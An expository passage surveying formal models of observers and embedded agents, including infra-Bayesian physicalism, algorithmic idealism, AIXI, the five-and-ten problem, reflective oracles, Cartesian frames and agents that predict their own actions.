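James Hartle and Mark Srednicki proposed treating the weights as a separate hypothesis. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), they criticised the common assumption that we are randomly selected from all observers. Someone who assumed this could reject a theory that predicts many inhabitants on Jupiter just because it would make humans unusual, without observing Jupiter.

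In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2010), they call the weights a xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. A physical theory T gives third-person probabilities for what the universe contains. Together with the weights ξ, it gives first-person probabilities for what we will observe. If T fixes which copies exist,

P(we see D) = Σ ξᵢ P(copy i sees D)

Observations then test the theory and the weights together. Suppose an observer considers the two rules in the lamp example equally likely. Seeing green raises the probability of the second rule to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 percent, and seeing red lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent. But one copy sees green and becomes more confident in the second rule, while the other sees red and becomes less confident. An outside observer would have predicted both results, so their combined evidence favours neither rule.

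The choice of weights can also determine whether we reject a theory. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer with our memories and 999 Boltzmann brains whose experiences are about to become chaotic. The probability that the next moment will be orderly is 1/1,000 with equal weights, and 1 if all the weight is on the ordinary observer. An orderly moment therefore favours the second choice by a factor of a thousand. Hartle and Srednicki's approach usefully makes this assumption explicit, but it also lets someone protect almost any theory by choosing suitable weights, unless there is independent reason to think those weights plausible.

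### What a bridge rule costs a learner

A reasoner that learns about the world from its inputs faces the same gap. Solomonoff induction, the standard idealised method, considers every program that could produce those inputs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares points out that Solomonoff's reasoner is outside the environment that produces its data. A realistic reasoner has to infer a universe that contains it and runs its computations. The laws of that universe don't specify which physical events are the reasoner's inputs, so a hypothesis about its data also needs a bridge rule.

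Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that this rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics do, because it has to translate something like a quantum wave function into the values of a camera's pixels. Before seeing any data, such a learner assigns about the same probability to being a clump of dust in space as to being a robot.

In Solomonoff induction, a rule a thousand bits long should add only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learning can be much slower. For example, an agent that must guess a password of 20 binary digits, and is rewarded only for the correct one, has over a million possibilities to try.

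A bridge rule also gives the learner's inputs an importance they don't have in physics. "All the pixels go black" is easy to describe in terms of inputs, so the hypothesis that the world behaves differently afterwards is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that it doesn't. The learner would then be unreasonably uncertain about what happens after someone throws a towel over its camera. A powerful agent in another universe could also exploit the learner's preference for short bridge rules by simulating its surroundings in a way that makes its inputs easier to locate. The learner might then become confident that it was in the simulation.

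### Asking which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel replace the bridge rule by asking which programs the universe is running. Their agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding out which inputs the universe runs that code on.

The mathematical tool for this is the bridge transform. It takes a joint belief about what programs output and what state the physical world is in, and returns a belief that also covers which facts about the programs' outputs are physically manifest. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different.

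For example, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp will be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The bridge transform then implies that the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It can't give an upper limit below 1, because a closer look at the world might reveal other traces of the program.

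This requires beliefs that leave some questions completely open. If the agent were already certain of a program's output, it couldn't meaningfully ask how the world would differ if the output were different. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent leave such questions open by representing its beliefs as sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

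In the world with two lamps, the bridge transform would show that the agent's program runs on both the input "green" and the input "red", but not which colour the agent should expect. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that, from the ordinary point of view, predicting which of several copies "I" will be might require an extra theory, but their agent can choose its actions without one. In their version for a selfish agent, the best-off copy determines how good the outcome is, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

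The most serious objection is that such an agent can only value having more computations run, never fewer. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It follows from the agent judging each plan by the worst case its beliefs allow. The agent can never rule out that a given program is running, so the worst case includes any program it dislikes, whatever it does, and that dislike can't affect its decisions.

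Suppose a selfish agent can only experience being in a red room or a green room. Let L be its loss, so that a higher number is worse. The principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

and the same with green in place of red. Even if the red room is a torture chamber, never existing can't be better than being in it, and adding a copy there can't make things worse. Many people would disagree.

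Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. Humans may not reason as perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be flawed. People who seem to prefer death to some experiences may not fully believe that death is the end. One could also accept the principle, odd as it looks. In a later comment, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the theory the best available guess. The first response seems the most natural, but it would mean the theory does not describe observers like us.

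### Starting from the observer instead of the world

All these approaches start with a world and try to find the observer's experience in it. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, starts with the observer and asks what it should expect to experience next. The paper opens with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it on a computer. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a simulation later, and that there are no further facts to be uncertain about.

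Müller thinks the patient's question deserves an answer. Nobody else can check the answer, because the simulated person will claim to have woken up from the deathbed whether or not the patient's experience continued. He calls predictions like this private, and wants a theory that covers them as well as the ordinary predictions of physics.

An earlier paper by Müller, *Law without Law* (2020), gives a mathematical version. It represents an observer's state as a string of bits and uses algorithmic probability to determine the chances of the next state. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs get more weight, but here the weights determine the actual chances of what happens next, not just a reasoner's estimates. Suppose an observer has seen 01 repeated many times. If the shortest program that continues the pattern is 20 bits long and the shortest one that breaks it is 30 bits long, the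 chance that the pattern breaks is 1 in 1,025, ignoring all other programs.

The rule doesn't mention an external world. Müller argues that one emerges because observers will very probably find that their experiences fit simple probabilistic laws, as if they lived in a world governed by them. Different observers will usually agree about this world, though Müller allows for exceptions. This approach treats the external world as an approximate description of what observers should expect, and it needs no bridge rule to connect that world to their experience.

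The two copies in the lamp example have the same memories and, if nothing else distinguishes their states, count as one observer state. The chance of seeing green depends on that state and the possible next ones, not on the number of rooms. For the same reason, Müller concludes that nobody should bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. He also concludes that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the experiences of the people in it, since the chances of their next experiences never depended on that particular computer.

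Algorithmic probability depends on the choice of programming language. This choice matters less as an observer's history gets longer, but its effect can be large when the history is short. No computer can calculate the probabilities exactly. The theory is also hard to test. It has to agree with ordinary physics wherever observers can compare their results, so its distinctive predictions concern cases like the patient's, where each observer can check the answer only for itself.

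## Formal models of agents that are part of their environment

Solomonoff induction describes a reasoner that only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, called AIXI, which became the standard mathematical ideal of an agent that is separate from its environment. Several later models are attempts to make AIXI, or something like it, part of its environment.

### AIXI

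AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step AIXI sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give this formula for the action AIXI takes at step k, if the exchange ends at step m:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left.

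- U is a universal computer and q is a program for it, which stands for one possible environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima describe planning. AIXI averages over what the environment might send, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and picks the action with the highest total.

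Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the history so far. The first is 20 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 21 bits long and gives 0 for the left button and 3 for the right. The first program has twice the weight of the second because it is one bit shorter, so the expected reward is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 for the left button and 1/3 × 3 = 1 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though it assigns a probability of 2/3 to getting no reward.

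AIXI has all five privileges of the external observer. It can receive observations without disturbing the environment, although its actions can disturb it. It remembers the whole history and considers every program, without running out of memory or time. The programs describe only the environment, so AIXI doesn't model its own state. They also output AIXI's observations directly, so it needs no bridge rule to find itself in a larger world.

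AIXI's predictions aren't events in its environment, which responds only to its actions. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains that AIXI's expected reward for a decision therefore cannot depend on how uncertain AIXI was that it would make that decision. So no one in the environment can exploit that uncertainty, as an agent who had studied AIXI might otherwise do.

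The mathematics of AIXI separates the agent from its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, but no computer can run AIXI itself, so its hypotheses would not include a world that contained AIXI or a second copy of it.

### Problems with removing the separation

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen, controls with buttons and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy is inside the environment that she is trying to influence. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant derive four connected problems from this:

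- Decision theory: how can Emmy compare actions when the one she will take is already a fact about the environment?
- Embedded world-models: how can she reason when not even one accurate hypothesis about the world fits in her memory?
- Robust delegation: how can she make sure that a more intelligent successor, or an improved version of herself, will keep her goals?
- Subsystem alignment: how can she prevent processes that she starts in pursuit of a subgoal from working against her?

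The five-and-ten problem illustrates the first of these. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. Calculating its expected payoff from taking the five then means dividing zero by zero.

An agent that relies on logical proof can end up taking the five. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

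1. If P has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The five really is worth 5, and the agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

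P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the five. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. The agent rejects the ten because of a claim about what would happen if it took the ten, and that claim is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation between agent and environment in two steps. First, they let the two share storage, so that the environment could change the agent. Second, they had the environment carry out all the agent's computations.

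For example, the environment might be a computer working on a long tape of bits, with the agent occupying a thousand of them. If another process changes one of those bits, it may change how the agent reasons or what it remembers. The agent can think only as fast as the environment runs it, and the rest of the tape keeps changing while it thinks.

Orseau and Ring present the result as the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. It combines two older ideas: Shane Legg's universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its performance across many environments, and Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run.

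Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the most extreme version captures all the problems of embeddedness. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. This criticism seems fair, since scoring patterns of bits gives little idea of how a high-scoring pattern would reason.

### Reflective oracles

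Even with unlimited computing power, two agents cannot always predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each knows the other's code. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither program ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly, because each would then make the choice that wins, and only one player can win.

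*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle, an imaginary device that gives programs answers they couldn't compute themselves. A program can query it about whether the probability that a machine M outputs 1 is greater than p, even if M uses the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

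In matching pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Each player builds a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(expected winnings from heads − expected winnings from tails + 1) / 2

The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. Player 1 wins with probability s₂ by choosing heads and 1 − s₂ by choosing tails. For player 2, the corresponding probabilities are 1 − s₁ and s₁. The two machines therefore output 1 with probabilities

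E₁: (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂

E₂: ((1 − s₁) − s₁ + 1) / 2 = 1 − s₁

If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would make player 1 choose heads, so s₁ would be 1. The probability for E₂ would then be 0, and player 2 would always choose tails, making s₂ equal to 0 and contradicting the assumption. If s₂ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. The only consistent value is s₂ = 1/2, which requires the oracle to answer player 2 at random, and it may do so only if s₁ is also 1/2. Both players therefore choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

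Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist and that agents that use them in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need a list of the other players, because their opponents are an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds.

The same method handles a counterpredictive device. If a device asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to light its blue bulb, and then does the opposite, it lights blue half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why no program can make the oracle wrong. A program can estimate a probability to any precision by asking more questions, but the oracle's random answers prevent it from finding the exact value and reacting to it.

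Fallenstein and colleagues give each agent a correct model of what each of its actions would cause, so reflective oracles don't solve the five-and-ten problem. All the agents also have to share one oracle. When two drivers choose a side of the road, for example, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and for each equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. The drivers coordinate only because the oracle they share already determines which side they take.

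### Learners that predict other learners

In Fallenstein and colleagues' work, the players know what game they are in and who else is playing. Players who have to learn this face the grain of truth problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game comes close to a Nash equilibrium if the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and each player's initial beliefs give some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

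This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player considers a set of strategies that the other might use. Player 1's best strategy, given its beliefs about player 2, may not be in the set that player 2 considers. Adding it to that set changes player 2's beliefs and hence player 2's best strategy, which may then be missing from player 1's set, and so on.

A small set of strategies can contain a best reply for any player who expects the opponent to use a strategy from that set. Wyeth and colleagues describe such a set for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen round, or until either player defects, and then defects forever.

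In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a much larger set, the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. It contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who consider the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They also showed that players who don't know the game can approach an equilibrium if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true.

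No ordinary program can work as a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter call the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

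### Cartesian frames

The agents in these models have a fixed list of actions, and the modeller decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents a framework for dividing the same set of possible worlds between agent and environment in several ways. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table showing which world results from each combination. Here is a frame with two options on each side.

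| | Cold day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | on, cold | on, warm |
| Heater off | off, cold | off, warm |

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column, and can prevent it if one row makes it false in every column. This agent can do both with "the heater is on", so it controls that fact. It can neither ensure nor prevent a cold day. Swapping rows and columns gives another frame for the same four worlds, in which the weather is the agent and controls whether the day is cold.

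To observe a fact, an agent must be able to make its choice depend on that fact. This agent can't observe whether it is cold, because neither row is "on if it is cold, off if it is warm". It could if the table also had that row and the opposite one, "off if it is cold, on if it is warm".

No agent can both control and observe the same fact. Suppose an agent could observe whether a heater was on, and could also choose to ensure that it was on or to ensure that it was off. It would then have the option "ensure the heater is off if it is on, and on if it is off". Under that option, the heater would be on exactly when it was off. The same contradiction arises with the counterpredictive device, P = 1 − P, and here it limits which options an agent can have.

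*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a frame as a dualistic division of a world in which the agent is still embedded. Frames have the advantage of treating the agent as a way of dividing the world, not as a separate substance, but they still assume that the agent can freely choose any of its rows. They also treat observing as having more rows, without describing the sensor or record that would make those rows possible.

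### Agents that predict their own actions

An embedded agent could treat its own choice as one more thing to predict. Wyeth and Hutter studied the simplest such agent, joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict a single sequence of its own actions and observations.

Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment that copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the environment having copied every action so far falls towards zero, whereas AIXI's usual model keeps this probability above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI fails because there may be no computable hypothesis that fits its actions, and the complexity of those actions can hide the simple rule that connects them to the observations.

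Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions, so the failure may never occur. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid the problem by including the agent among its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after every action as well as every observation, so it can learn about the rest of the world from its own choices.

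Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against another agent that may be similar to it, and considers four kinds of universe.

| Own choice | Other agent's choice | Probability | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 0.4 | 3 |
| cooperate | defect | 0.1 | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 0.1 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the last two rows, so the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 and the expected payoff is 2.4. If it defects, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so it cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about the other player separate from its own choice would expect the other player to cooperate half the time in either case. Its expected payoff would be 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

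Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links between agents follow from preferring short programs. If each of two different agents takes 1,000 bits to describe, the pair may take 2,000, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000. If K is the length of the shortest description, the degree of similarity between the agent's policy π and its environment ν in a universe λ is, up to a constant, roughly

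K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ)

This has the same form as mutual information, with program lengths in place of entropies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's weights always link an agent's policy to its environment in this way, whatever the programming language.

Being embedded isn't enough to make an agent cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents are embedded, but they judge an action only by what it causes. They would defect in this game, since mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, so they also consider what an action indicates about the other agent. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and the theorems about prediction don't settle it.

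With a reflective oracle, these agents belong to the set of universes they consider. Their predictions then converge on the truth, including those about one another and themselves. To avoid dividing by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem, the agent must give every possible action a nonzero probability, which it does if the set includes a universe that acts completely at random.

But the agent can still undervalue an action that it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of behaving in a deterministic environment, there are starting beliefs that make that behavior look best. For example, the agent may believe that departing from its habits would be strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It then keeps to its habits and never finds out that it was wrong. This closely resembles the false argument against taking the ten-dollar bill.

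Another problem arises when an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, because it relies on its self-model for everything it will do after those steps. Elliot Catt and colleagues had conjectured that such an agent would eventually plan as well as AIXI under reasonable assumptions, but Meulemans and colleagues found a counterexample. Agents that gradually plan further ahead do approach the best response to their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can run their ideal agents, that the agents must all share an oracle, and that their work doesn't solve safe self-modification.

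### An automaton inside its environment

An agent smaller than its world may never be able to finish learning. *The World Is Bigger!*, by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), builds this limit into its environments. These can carry out any computation and are made of cells that all follow the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The environment simulates the agent, a finite automaton whose inputs, outputs and internal state are all cells. One rule updates the agent's state and another determines its output.

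In the Game of Life, a block of 10 by 10 cells has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. Its next state depends on the block and the 44 cells around it. Predicting its state two steps ahead requires the block and the 96 cells in the two rings around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if all outside influence on an embedded automaton's internal state passes through its inputs, the automaton can be described as an ordinary agent interacting with a partly hidden environment. They also prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

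They propose that such an agent should seek interactivity, which they define as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes the agent's inputs and outputs. If the next stretch of behaviour takes 100 bits to describe on its own and 10 bits given the past, the agent's interactivity is 90 bits. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple to describe. So does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from past experience, and the agent's capacity limits how high the score can be.

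No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate interactivity from prediction errors. They compare a predictor that stops learning now with one that keeps learning. The agent scores well if the first would predict its future behaviour badly and the second would predict it well. It can't score well by settling into a routine, because once there is nothing left to learn, the two predictors do equally well.

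In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. It used a linear function to predict them and a neural network to choose them. When the network was a deep ReLU network, a common type that sets negative signals to zero, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable pattern. With a deep linear network, which has no such step, the agent stayed interactive by producing a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could predict the wave for a while, but predicting it for long required continued learning. Making the network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

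These experiments test whether learning methods can keep adapting, not whether the theory of embedding is correct. The agents were ordinary neural networks with no outside environment, and Lewandowski and colleagues don't suggest building an agent in the Game of Life. An earlier proposal, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), uses a cellular automaton as the environment. A learner predicts the visible part of a one-dimensional automaton called Rule 110 while a hidden region keeps influencing what it sees. A learner with more capacity predicts better, but it must never stop learning, and some of the algorithms tested did stop.

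### Which privileges each model removes

The table compares the models with AIXI. "Kept" means that the agent still has the outside observer's privilege.

| Model | Reads without touching | Blank, unlimited memory | Own state left out | Predictions are not events | No bridge rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Orseau and Ring | depends on the environment's law | removed | removed | removed | kept: the modeller marks the agent's bits |
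| Reflective oracles | kept | kept | removed: the agent is a program in the world | removed | kept: the agent knows which program it is |
| Cartesian frames | kept | not modelled | partly removed: worlds include its choices | not modelled | kept: the modeller chooses the frame |
| Meulemans and colleagues | kept | kept | partly removed: universes include its behaviour | removed | kept: its actions and observations come labelled |
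| Lewandowski and colleagues | depends on the environment's law | limited, but blanking may be free | removed | removed | kept: the modeller marks the automaton's cells |

The agents in these models don't have to work out which part of the world they are. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses that question directly, but it requires a monotonicity principle, which is a drawback.

### Do the models include the cost of observing?

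AIXI can learn that its observations disturb the environment. One of its programs could describe the pointer measurement, and AIXI would then allow for the kick when planning. But AIXI's record of the result is outside the environment. If it receives ten bits per step, it has stored ten million bits after a million steps, and the model doesn't include a source for the blank records. The same is true of the agents that use reflective oracles, including those of Meulemans and colleagues.

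When an agent's record is part of the environment, what the record uses up depends on the environment's law. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell dies, so a grid with one live cell and an empty grid both become empty. The law is therefore irreversible, and an agent made of cells can erase a record without storing its old contents anywhere. Under a reversible law, the counting argument would apply to the agent's records, and so would Landauer's bound if the surroundings were in thermal equilibrium. One could build a model of an embedded agent with such a law, since reversible automata can carry out any computation, but Lewandowski and colleagues don't require their environments to be reversible.

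In the Game of Life, an agent can read a cell directly only if the two are neighbours. The local rule makes neighbours affect each other, so the agent's cells also help determine what that cell does next. Whether this disturbs the cell depends on the pattern around it.

These models describe how an agent should reason and choose when other things in its world can predict, copy or outgrow it. The physical models describe the physical resources needed to obtain a single bit, but most of their observers don't choose anything. A model that did both would let an agent decide whether a measurement was worth the blank record it used up.

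### When the separation is a good approximation

Many problems offer a strong case for continuing to treat agents as separate from their environment. Fallenstein and colleagues set out to remove the special status of players, but they still defend the perfect reasoner of classical decision theory as a "tractable first approximation". This model of the reasoner underlies much work in statistics, economics and computer science.

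Wyeth and Hutter think Hutter was justified in giving environments their own mathematical treatment, because it is so difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* similarly warns that embedded models are awkward for approximating ideal agents, because AIXI would have to compute an environment that contains it.

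The separation between agent and environment can even be exact. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an automaton counts as an ordinary separate agent if everything outside it affects its internal state only through its inputs. Meulemans and colleagues note that one can always construct a separate agent that behaves just like their embedded one, by giving it a single environment that already contains all the embedded agent's predictions. They object that this hides the agent's uncertainty about which universe it lives in, which matters if the agent uses that uncertainty to decide what to explore. Since the two agents act identically, the objection is about how the agent reaches its predictions.

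Meulemans and colleagues also accept that causal decision theory is correct for an agent that is separate from what it models. An astronomer predicting a comet's return is close enough to this case. Treating the agent as separate is a much worse approximation for AI agents built from the same underlying model. Meulemans and colleagues expect people to deploy vast numbers of such agents, and each agent's choice is then evidence about what many of the others will do.
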